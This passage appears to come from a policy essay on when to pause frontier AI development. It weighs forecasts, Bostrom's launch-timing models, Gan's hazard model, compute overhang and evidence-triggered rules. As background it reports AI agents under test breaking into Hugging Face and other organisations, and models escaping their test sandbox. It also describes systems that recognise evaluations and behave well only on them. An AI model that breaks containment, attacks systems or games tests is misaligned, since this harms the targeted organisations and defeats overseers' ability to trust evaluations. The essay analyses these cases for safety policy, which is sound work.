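For deciding when to pause, it is more useful to forecast when research will be automated, because Gan's scenario begins at about that time. His month 0 is the full automation of software engineering, which should come no later than an AI that makes research staff unnecessary. So if Lifland and his colleagues are right, the takeoff period will probably start before the end of 2027.

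### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project's record is unusually easy to check because its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, made many numerical predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on these measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the estimated pace to about 75% of that predicted.

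METR's report then suggested that the forecasters had underestimated progress on the measure they cared about most. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up research by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. But the scenario also predicted, as Naam notes, that models would by now complete tasks that take people months, and METR's latest figure is a week. The forecasters therefore seem to have overestimated what models can do and underestimated how much use a company can make of them.

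Others underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Early in 2026 the post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in the horizon, then about tenfold a year, would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, though the slowdown may yet come. METR's researchers are not confident about the next 12 months. They saw no significant bottleneck, but changed their minds several times about where one might be.

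Shifting all these forecasts in the same direction would not correct them. If someone had learned in February that AI Futures overestimated the pace of progress, and had cut its predicted pace by a third from then on, their forecasts would have been far off by November.

### What the spread does to a fixed date

Suppose a one-year pause is well timed only if it starts within the year before AI takes over AI research. Someone who thinks AI will do so within two years, with every date equally likely, can pick a start date that has a 50% chance of being right. If the range is ten years, the best possible chance is 10%.

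Suppose they can't decide between the schools, so they give a 50% chance to arrival in 2027 or 2028 and spread the other 50% evenly over the following twenty years.

| Pause starts | Too early | Well timed | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| January 2028 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| January 2030 | 45% | 2.5% | 52.5% |

A compromise start date of 2030 does worst, because it is well timed only if AI takes over research in that year, which neither school thinks likely. The pause would come too late if the fast school is right, and probably years too early if the slow school is right. Averaging the forecasts therefore doesn't help anyone pick a date. The two errors also aren't equally bad, because so much of the danger in Gan's scenario falls late in the takeoff period.

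Mowshowitz writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

The forecasts also change faster than governments act. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that AI would replace human researchers before 2029. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues thought this was likely to happen in 2027. If Congress had started writing a date into law in August based on his forecast, the date would almost certainly have been obsolete before the vote.

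## What is counted as the cost of waiting

Two people could agree on how dangerous AI is, how fast it is improving and how quickly safety research works, and still choose different dates for a pause because they count different costs of waiting. In Gan's model, the only cost of delay is the danger of running the current AI for longer. Other people also count the benefits that advanced AI might have brought in the meantime, especially in medicine.

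About 170,000 people die every day, or 31 million in six months. If a superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths from the day it started work, about 31 million people would die in a six-month delay who could have been saved. If it killed everyone instead, the same delay would give everyone six more months to live. Bostrom weighs these possibilities in detail in his paper on the timing of superintelligence.

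### The surgery comparison

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. The patient might die during the operation, but will die fairly soon without it. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, but the patient could have a heart attack first.

His simplest calculation compares life expectancies. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when

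(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This result comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom told a critic that he wanted to answer opponents of AI who suggest that even fairly modest risks would shorten the average life, and that he did not mean to show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

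### How long a wait is worth it

The choice is usually about when to launch, not whether to. A simple rule for choosing the date needs three quantities: the risk p that a launch today would end in catastrophe, the rate g at which safety work reduces that risk, and the rate m at which people die while they wait.

A person benefits from a launch only if they live to see it and it goes well. A short extra wait reduces their chance of living to see it by a fraction m per year. It raises the chance that the launch goes well by a fraction g × p/(1 − p) per year. Waiting pays as long as the second number is larger, so the best time to launch is when

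p/(1 − p) = m/g

Bostrom credits a 2021 model by Binder with the same condition, that the proportional rate of safety improvement should equal the background hazard.

The rule is simpler than Bostrom's formula because it ignores the value of the years before the launch, which makes little difference when 1,400 years follow it. The table uses his death rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life, and an initial launch risk of 50%. The results are simplified arithmetic, not forecasts.

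| Rate at which risk falls (g) | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 a year | Up to 71% | None |
| 0.1 a year | 20% | About 9 years |
| 0.69 a year (halving every year) | 3.5% | About 4 years |

An early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting one year raises the chance of success from 50% to only 50.5%, while 2.5% of the people who might have benefited die. If the risk halves every year, only a sixteenth of it remains after four years, so waiting longer gains little. The longest optimal wait, a little over nine years, comes when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

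The best wait depends as much on the death rate as on the rate of safety progress, and Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the next few years. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Bostrom's figure is higher because he spreads the deaths of everyone now alive evenly over time, although most of them are young and will die decades from now. At 0.75%, the best wait for g = 0.1 is about 20 years instead of 9. For people now alive, it is probably between 9 and 20 years, since their death rate will rise as they age.

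Better medicine would also lengthen the best wait. If doctors cut the death rate Bostrom assumes by 90% without superintelligence, the best wait at g = 0.1 would be about 30 years. Bostrom makes a similar point about anti-ageing treatments. Some readers complained that he explores this possibility without estimating how likely it is. The complaint is fair because the surgery comparison is much less persuasive if the patient can get a drug that works nearly as well.

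These waits include the time developers would need anyway, so a pause only has to cover the rest. If the best launch date is nine years away and developers would otherwise launch in two, pauses and slowdowns have to add seven years. If developers would not be ready for twenty years, no pause is needed. So two people who accept the nine-year wait could still disagree about pausing if one expects superintelligence in 2028 and the other in 2047.

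### What the extra years are worth

In the 97% figure, a year of life a thousand years from now counts as much as one next year. Many people care less about the distant future simply because it is distant, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At an annual rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one now.

With this discounting, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so a successful launch would offer less than twice the value of the present life instead of 35 times. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would rise to about 72%.

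Bostrom adds these considerations to his timing model one after another. The table shows his results for an initial risk of 50%.

| What the model counts | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| With discounting, and life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
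| With all of the above and risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

These differences in values can move the date by decades if safety research works slowly, but they hardly affect it if the research works quickly. People who expect a year or two of safety work to be enough, as Amodei does, therefore have much less to argue about than people who expect it to take many years.

Discounting does not always favour waiting. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, an impatient person would want to launch sooner.

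Bostrom's allowance for risk aversion is probably too small for many people. He takes its value from research in health economics. Leaving discounting aside, that value implies that a person would accept a coin flip between dying at once and living about 2.6 times as long as they otherwise would. Someone with 40 years left would risk all of them for an even chance of about 102. Plenty of people would refuse, and using their preferences in the model would lead to a later launch.

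### The old and the young

The best date also differs from person to person. Bostrom finds that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. The first group has less to lose, and the old and ill may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch.

Under the simple rule, old and young people can want very different launch dates. Suppose the launch risk is 50% and falls by about 10% a year (g = 0.1). Someone with 10 years left to live has a death rate of about 10% a year, so they should want a launch immediately. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 12.5 years, and probably longer, because a young person's risk of death is very low at first.

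Many governments give extra weight to the people who are worst off. Bostrom argues that doing so here would move the best date earlier, because the worst off include the old and the sick. He also considers the opposite view, that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. On that view the young have more at stake, and the best date moves later.

He rejects the full-life view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value another year, but much weaker evidence that anyone would value their thousandth year as much as their eightieth.

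Patients normally decide for themselves whether to have surgery, which is one weakness of the comparison. With superintelligence, an 80-year-old who wants the operation and a 20-year-old who doesn't must have it on the same day or not at all. Whoever chooses the date imposes a risk of death on people who would have chosen a different date.

### Whether future generations count

All these calculations count only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might be born later, which makes extinction much worse than the deaths of eight billion people. On that view, the main cost of waiting is the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first.

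Nobody knows that chance. If we replace the 2.5% death rate with 0.1% a year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the best wait rises from about 4 years to about 8 at g = 0.69, from about 9 years to about 39 at g = 0.1, and from nothing to about 170 years at g = 0.01.

The next table compares four launch dates at g = 0.1, again with an initial risk of 50%. The third column gives the share of people now alive who could expect to live to see a successful launch. The last column gives humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

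| Launch | Launch risk | People now alive who benefit | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| In 19 years | 7% | 57% | 91% |
| In 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

Both views favour waiting nine years over launching now, but they disagree about waiting longer. Waiting from year 9 to year 39 adds 16 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, but 27% of the people now alive lose their chance of a vastly longer life. A government could not determine from any measurement of AI whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

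Bostrom also planned to analyse the impersonal view but left it for future work. He warns that a full judgement about timing would have to include important factors that his paper omits. In an earlier paper, from 2003, he took the impersonal view and showed that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's new paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But Haggstrom's reading has some basis, since Bostrom also sums up the practical upshot as moving quickly towards advanced AI and being ready to slow down before full deployment. Part of his reason is that he expects safety work to speed up once such systems exist.

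Several readers objected in online discussions that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. These readers said that people want their children to live well, and that most would be horrified by the end of humanity even if it came after their own deaths. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live long enough to benefit from AI, so concern for family can be a reason against waiting as well as for it. He said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it was worth working out what it implies as one part of a more complicated ethics.

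He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend far more on services for the living than on preventing climate change. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic seems right, and the difference has a large effect on the launch date. If people now alive would give up a tenth of their own chance of benefiting for the sake of later generations, the launch in the table moves from year 9 to year 19 and the launch risk falls from 20% to 7%.

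Another objection is that the model gives the same score to a 20% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of a randomly chosen 20% of people. Most people would think it monstrous to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet the gamble could be even worse, because it might leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom replied that some people care about how unequal the outcome is, as well as how unequal the chances are. That could explain why the certain deaths seem worse, but it doesn't answer the point about descendants.

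Critics also pointed out that Bostrom's model leaves out the possibility that a failed launch could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude. Including it would favour a later launch if safety work made such an outcome less likely. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a given chance of misalignment easier to accept.

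Some people think future generations should have much less influence on the date. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that AI does not need a special framework just because it might cause extinction. The essay traces the extraordinary weight some thinkers give extinction back to Bostrom's own earlier work, and favors judging AI with the ordinary tools of policy, as people judge housing or medicine. A government that followed this advice would count the deaths of patients alive today as a central cost of a pause.

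Philosophers have not settled the question either. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* describes what many have long considered the most serious objection to such views. Suppose parents can have either a child whose life will be barely worth living or, later, a different child whose life will be wonderful. Having the first child harms nobody, since that child would otherwise never have existed. A strict person-affecting view therefore permits it, which strikes many people as wrong. The same reasoning applies to AI, because a delay of several decades would change who is born. If an early launch left later generations with poor lives that were still worth living, then on a strict person-affecting view it would have harmed none of them. However, a growing number of philosophers accept that conclusion, and others have built broader person-affecting views that avoid it.

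### What extra wealth is worth

AI might also make people much richer, and the cost of delay depends on how much they would value the extra money. The economist Charles Jones studied this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises the paper, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and so in effect chooses when to begin a permanent pause. Jones finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

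A simplified calculation with assumed numbers shows why. Let the AI raise consumption by 10% a year and carry a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and assume that a year of life now is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. The planner wants the highest value of a year of life when the AI stops, multiplied by the chance that humanity is still there to enjoy it. Two people might value a year of life like this:

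| Value of a year of life | When to stop the AI | Consumption by then | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 7 − 1/c | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

Both people place the same value on a year of life today and on the first extra dollar. For the first person, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year. For the second, no amount of wealth can raise that value above 7, so they soon have little reason to keep risking everything for more. Although they agree about growth and danger, the second would stop the AI more than 35 years before the first.

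Jones also finds that people should accept a much larger total risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, since a rich person can enjoy another decade as much as the last. Someone who sees little value in getting much richer could still want a late or short pause if they expected AI to cure diseases that would otherwise kill them.

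## Pausing now or waiting for stronger systems

Most people who think AI development should pause at some point want the pause either as soon as possible or once AI is about as capable as the researchers who build it. Those who would wait think a pause would achieve more then. The two groups disagree about how quickly safety research produces results, how much time the leading country can spare, how fast governments can act, and what effect the computing power built up during a pause would have afterwards.

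### What researchers can learn now and later

Bostrom sums up the case for waiting as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go faster once human-level systems exist, presumably because researchers could study those systems directly and use them in the work.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument could be. Suppose that launching the system carries a 50% risk, and that each year of research cuts the remaining risk by 5% before the system exists and by 90% once it does. Ten years of delay before the system exists would lower the risk to 30%, while one year of delay after it exists would lower it to 5%. Anyone who believed these numbers would save the whole pause for the period between building the system and launching it.

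But a finished system can do harm before anyone deploys it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, and so were the Anthropic models that breached three organisations. A developer who stops just short of deployment still has to contain a system much more capable than the ones in those tests.

AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, and supporters of an early pause expect it to help capabilities more. Developers can easily measure whether a model has become more capable, and AI has improved fastest at work with measurable results. METR's November tests fit this pattern, since the models did well on checkable tasks but produced no useful designs for new evaluations. On capabilities, the Indian Express reports that in August an Anthropic research fellow published early evidence that models may be getting closer to training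 other models, but this has little bearing on whether they can make their successors safe.

A pause could allow exceptions. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI proposes that regulators approve particular training runs, so that researchers can learn from larger models whose safety they can assure. This would keep some of the benefit of waiting, though regulators would have to rely on the same imperfect tests as everyone else.

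Amodei thinks researchers no longer need to wait for stronger systems. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so he expects much from an extra year or two. Lifland doubts that people are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans to have AI speed up the research. He finds those plans nebulous.

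Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to be optimistic, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to set a good example. This is a reason to discount Amodei's confidence, but it doesn't show he is wrong.

The two men may disagree less than they seem to. Gan's formula gives the minimum time a lab would need to make the final model of the takeoff period safe enough to run, if it devoted all its computing power to safety research. The table applies the formula to two targets and several rates of learning. The 17-month figure is Gan's own calculation, and the others are calculated from his assumptions.

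| Speed of safety research | Hazard below about 5% a month | Hazard below 0.1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Twice Gan's rate | 9 months | 17 months |
| Gan's rate | 17 months | 34 months |
| Half | 34 months | 5.6 years |
| A quarter | 5.7 years | 11 years |

Without safety research, this model's hazard would be 2.82 a month, so even the weaker target requires cutting it by a factor of 57. The table includes both "a year or two" and "many years". Someone could get the longer estimate by believing that research works four times more slowly, or by wanting a much lower risk. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, so neither man can settle this with data.

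The closest available measurement is how quickly developers fix known problems. Between Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, the rate at which Anthropic's models reached outside their test sandbox halved about every six weeks. If the danger of AI fell that fast, even a short pause would be extremely valuable. However, the rate may have fallen partly because Mythos 5.2 was more likely to treat a task as a possible test. Anthropic also already knew about the sandbox problem, whereas Lifland is worried about future systems, which may have new problems.

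Uncertainty about how safety research works gives some support to pausing early. Gan reran his scenario under ten different assumptions about how it might work. An early pause that moved computing power into safety research lowered the probability of catastrophe under all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points. A cap on monthly risk, which mostly slows the late stages, lowered the probability by 74 points in the best case but raised it by 24 points in the worst.

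All ten versions start at month 0, when AI that fully automates software engineering arrives. They are evidence for pausing early in the takeoff period, but they don't show that a pause in December 2026 would work as well.

### Spending the lead

A country that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. According to AI Futures Project estimates reported by Gan, the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would need about a year to catch up, probably because it has fewer chips and makes slower progress. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites a similar estimate from Amodei's second essay, that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

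A single company has even less time, since Amodei also thinks American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him saying Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June.

The leader can use up its head start only once. If the United States paused for a year in 2027 and China caught up, the United States could not pause alone again in 2028 without falling behind. Anyone arguing for a one-sided pause now therefore has to show that it would reduce the danger more than a pause of the same length later.

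Gan's formulas give a 15% probability of catastrophe if a year-long pause starts at month 0 and computing moves from capabilities work to safety research. The next table extends the formulas to a pause today. It assumes that running today's models carries no risk of catastrophe and that everything learned now will still apply later, so it overstates the benefits of an immediate pause.

| What a month of research teaches now, compared with month 0 | A year's pause now | A year's pause now and another at month 0 |
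|---|---|---|
| The same | 14% | 2% |
| Half as much | 37% | 5% |
| A quarter | 55% | 9% |
| A tenth | 67% | 12% |

A country that can pause for only one year would do much better to wait until month 0 if researchers would learn half as much from a pause now as from one then. If they would learn the same amount, the date hardly matters, and the country might as well pause now in case it misjudges when month 0 will arrive.

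An international pause changes this choice because the rivals stop too. The leader keeps its lead and can pause both now and later. This is the case in the last column, where pausing now lowers the danger in every row, even if researchers learn little. People would still wait longer for new medicines, and the agreement would have to hold, but nobody would need to save the pause for the best moment. I suspect some people who disagree about pausing now are picturing different pauses, one by the United States alone and the other by everyone.

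PauseAI accepts that one country has little incentive to stop alone, so it proposes an international treaty with penalties for countries that break it. It also argues that governments could detect large-scale secret development, because they could track chip sales and because frontier training needs enormous amounts of power and custom buildings.

Lifland's plan uses part of the lead to try to get an agreement. He hopes stopping first would show China that the United States is serious. Suppose six months of talks failed, leaving only six months for month 0. If researchers had learned at half speed during the talks, the probability of catastrophe would be about 23%, compared with 15% if the country had saved the whole year. If the talks succeeded and allowed both full pauses, the probability would be 5%. On these numbers, the attempt is worthwhile if the talks have more than about a 44% chance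 of success.

That required chance would be lower if, as Lifland believes, a one-year lead could never make the risk small. It would be higher if the talks dragged on.

### How long it takes to stop

Waiting for the right moment only works if governments can stop AI development quickly once it arrives. Supporters of an immediate pause doubt that they can. They argue that AI would keep advancing while officials debated, drafted rules and negotiated. If officials began only when everyone was confident that the models were dangerous, they would be starting very late. PauseAI thinks that getting from protests to a working treaty could take many years.

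Some participants in online discussions reply that governments have already acted fast. They point out that in mid-2026 the US government imposed controls on Anthropic's Fable and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. One argues that Washington could achieve most of a domestic pause by telling the few big companies to stop and working out the details later.

This is decent evidence that a government can hold up a release quickly. It is weaker evidence about a pause in development, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. It is no evidence of how quickly the United States and China could agree on inspections. A country that wanted an international pause at month 0 would therefore probably have to start negotiating well before then, even if it did not yet want to stop its own companies.

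Stopping at human-level AI might also be harder than stopping now:

- Human-level AI would be worth a great deal of money, so companies would lobby much harder to keep it and improve it.
- If one person with such an AI could do the work of a research team, inspectors would find secret research much harder to catch.
- A company near the end of the race would have to choose between a certain loss from stopping and an uncertain catastrophe from carrying on. Its managers would be under strong pressure to decide that the catastrophe was unlikely.
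- Cheap machines that can replace human workers would change society in ways nobody can predict, and a plan made in 2026 might no longer fit.

The people who make these arguments also acknowledge an important reason to wait. Many people already dislike AI, and if it starts taking their jobs, they may demand a pause that politicians would refuse today.

Events in 2026 partly support that hope. Amodei and Altman did not sign the 2023 letter, but after the Hugging Face attack Amodei called for slower progress. Altman and Elon Musk backed him, and Hassabis said the direction was correct, according to The Indian Express. More capable models and a frightening incident made company heads more willing to slow down, at least in public. But none of them stopped frontier development, and the companies had more to lose from stopping than they did in 2023.

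PauseAI responds to this uncertainty with advice it attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which is to treat an uncertain deadline as if it were the earliest one possible. For example, a student who doesn't know whether an essay is due on Monday or Friday should finish it by Monday.

The advice works well for the student because finishing early does little harm, but pausing early can lose the whole lead if the pause is one-sided. If researchers learn half as much now as they will at month 0, a pause now leaves a 37% probability of catastrophe. Waiting leaves 15% if the government stops on time, but 50% if it doesn't stop until month 15. Pausing now is better only if the chance of the government stopping that late is above roughly 60%.

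If we learn only a quarter as much from research now, a one-sided pause now leaves 55%, which is worse than starting the pause at month 15. Russell's advice is much easier to accept if everyone pauses together and can pause again.

### Whether an early pause would spoil later ones

Some people worry that a pause in which nothing terrible happened would look like a false alarm. The public might resent the cost, opponents would organise, and a second pause might be impossible when it was needed. Supporters of an early pause expect it to make a later one easier. They argue that many people oppose a pause mainly because they think it can't be done, and that a government which has done it once will have the staff, inspectors and experience to do it again.

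There has been no earlier AI pause, so people argue by analogy with Covid. The pandemic left scientists better prepared, but it may have made the public less willing to accept restrictions. There is some reason to expect less resentment of an AI pause than of a lockdown, because most people could keep using the chatbots they already have and would notice very little. Investors and AI companies would certainly notice.

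Reactions to Anthropic's six-week delay suggest that even a small pause attracts hostility. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objected that rules for frontier labs would let established companies shut out competitors. Tech Trenches complained that nobody outside Anthropic saw the training run's original date or will see the new one, so the public has only the company's word that the run was delayed. It also noted that the company's shares rose about 7% that morning, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

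The complaint about verification is more useful than the other one to people planning a pause. If outsiders can't tell whether a company has stopped, supporters can't use the pause to prove that stopping is possible, and cynics can call it marketing. An early pause would be better practice for a later one if inspectors confirmed it.

The length of a pause matters as well. PauseAI wants a pause to last until there is broad agreement that developers know how to build frontier AI safely, which would avoid the embarrassment of restarting after six months with nothing solved. But PauseAI reports Bostrom's concern that growing fear of AI could one day make all of it taboo or illegal, so that humanity never gets the benefits. To prevent this, PauseAI proposes stating the conditions for resuming in advance and restricting only the largest general models. Stating conditions helps only if developers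 can meet them. Elsewhere, PauseAI says that development should resume when "provably safe" AI becomes possible, and nobody knows whether it ever will.

I don't think anyone can say with much confidence whether an early pause would make a later one more likely. It probably depends on whether the public sees something useful come out of the early pause.

### Computing power that piles up

A compute overhang is computing power that accumulates during a pause and allows faster progress afterwards. PauseAI quotes Nora Belrose's warning that if the computing power a given sum buys kept doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, AI systems would be at least 16 times as fast after a ten-year pause, and developers could use the improvement all at once. PauseAI thinks there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely, but would also pause relevant hardware improvements.

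Gan isolates the effect by imagining a 12-month pause during which nobody learns anything about safety. In his scenario, a lab's computing power doubles every six months because the lab buys more and better chips. After a year's pause it has four times as much, which makes its research twice as fast. If the pause starts at month 0, the takeoff to top-expert AI then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months.

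In Gan's model, this makes the pause slightly helpful rather than harmful. The lab spends a year running a fairly harmless model, which adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. It then spends less time running each of the more dangerous models that follow, which removes 0.201. The net change of −0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%.

The date matters because by month 12.8 the hazard of running the current model is nearly ten times as high as at month 0, and the extra exposure cancels the time saved later. A pause that starts after month 12.8 and produces no new knowledge raises the probability. A pause starting in month 16 would raise it to about 89%, according to Gan's formula.

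The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that computing power keeps growing during the pause. If it didn't, the lab would get no faster, and a pause at month 0 in which nobody learned anything would raise the probability by 0.7 points. The second is that building models twice as fast makes each month of building only twice as dangerous. People who fear an overhang tend to doubt this, because humans would have less time to notice problems between models. If doubling the speed quadrupled the monthly danger, the same pause at month 0 would raise the probability from 75% to about 78%.

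Either way, the overhang from a one-year pause changes the probability by a few points. In the same scenario, a year of safety research at month 0 lowers the probability by 60 points. So the overhang is a poor reason to reject a short pause in which researchers learn a lot, but it strengthens the case against one in which they learn little.

Longer pauses are more worrying. The AI Futures Project itself warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ended. If chips kept accumulating at Gan's rate for five years, a lab would have about a thousand times as much computing power, and the whole climb would take about a month. That rate seems unlikely to last through a pause, since companies would have less reason to buy chips. With only the hardware improvements that Belrose describes, five years would give a lab four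 times the computing power, the same as one year in Gan's scenario. Anyone who wants a pause of many years therefore has good reason to support limits on chip purchases as well as training.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Amodei is a useful test of these arguments because he thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 but is necessary now.

Amodei objected to the 2023 proposal because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. According to him, the models of the day could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks a month of research in 2023 taught very little compared with a month of research at month 0 in the table above.

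He may well be right about the research, but a pause in 2023 might have achieved other things. Governments could have used six months to start building inspection systems or to practise stopping, neither of which requires a deceptive model to study. The Indian Express reports that other critics of the letter, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, thought it ignored the misuse of existing AI in favour of hypothetical threats.

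Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind in 2026. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly, he says, because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have caused catastrophic damage.

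He also told CBS News (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026) that AI's exponential growth was a warning sign. Exponential growth alone can't explain the change, since METR's time horizon had been growing exponentially since 2019. If Amodei is right, what was new in 2026 was that the growth had sped up and AI was causing much of the increase.

His reason for not slowing down in 2023 was that researchers could learn too little from the models of the time. By that standard, a slowdown would have become useful before the summer of 2026, because researchers were already running deception tests on models in 2025. His reasons for slowing down now are different. The acceleration and the attack affected his view of how near the danger was, but neither shows that safety research had suddenly become more productive.

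The attack is the more awkward of the two to base a date on. If OpenAI's containment had worked in July, its agents would have had the same tendencies, but Amodei would have had one less reason to call for a slowdown in September.

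## Rules that respond to evidence instead of a fixed date

Amodei changed his mind about slowing down in response to events in 2026, not on a date he had chosen beforehand. A government could similarly decide in advance what evidence would start a pause and what evidence would end it. It could then act without having to predict when AI will become dangerous, as long as it recognised the danger in time.

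The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the main difficulty the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on weak evidence may act needlessly, but one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. Karnofsky (2024) describes much the same problem in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He thinks research could eventually produce a mature understanding of the risks, but this could easily take decades. He therefore favours rough rules that companies adopt now and keep revising, much as they release early versions of their products. His main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company commits to taking stated precautions if a model gains a stated ability.

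Karnofsky suggests that critics should focus less on thin justifications and more on how often companies revise their rules. That is sensible while mistakes do little harm. But a company can use a revision to weaken a rule, so frequent revision is only a good sign if somebody checks what changed.

### Choosing a policy instead of a date

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. In the model, a developer has a system it could launch, but nobody knows how risky it is. Safety work steadily lowers the risk. Each time the risk has fallen by another 20%, the developer runs a new test and then decides whether to launch or keep working. By the time the risk has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, the developer has about ten test results.

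In this model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and late if it keeps failing them, rather than on a fixed date. Bostrom compares a developer who follows this plan with one who starts with the same beliefs but has no tests. Testing improves the expected result, sometimes because the launch comes sooner and sometimes because it is safer.

An example with made-up numbers shows when such a plan beats a fixed date. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 1% or an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe at launch. Five more years of safety work would divide either risk by eight, but at Bostrom's death rate about 12% of the people now alive would die during that time. Five years is close to the best fixed wait with these numbers. As in his model, the system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. If it fails any test, the developer does the five years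 of work. The table gives the chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch.

| Rule | System never recognises a test | System recognises half of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 60% | 60% |
| Wait five years whatever happens | 84% | 84% |
| Launch after one pass | 83% | 71% |
| Launch after two passes in a row | 88% | 78% |
| Launch after four passes in a row | 89% | 85% |

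A developer who trusted a single pass would do slightly worse than one who ignored the tests and waited. Requiring two passes is better than any fixed date if the system can't recognise the tests. If it recognises half of them and behaves well on those, requiring two passes is worse than waiting, and the developer needs about four to do better. Whether responding to evidence is better than picking a date therefore depends on how good the tests are and how many passes the rule demands. Bostrom adds that tests are only worth having if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

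The same reasoning applies to the start of a pause. In the earlier example of someone torn between short and long forecasts, the best fixed date had a 25% chance of falling in the year before AI takes over AI research. A government that waited for a warning sign would do better if the sign had more than a 25% chance of appearing in that year.

Economists have studied related problems. Gan cites Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), who consider a regulator that doesn't know whether evidence of a technology's dangers will build up gradually, arrive all at once in a disaster, or never come. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which changes as the regulator learns. Any rule does badly in some of these cases, but the adaptive limit has the least bad worst case.

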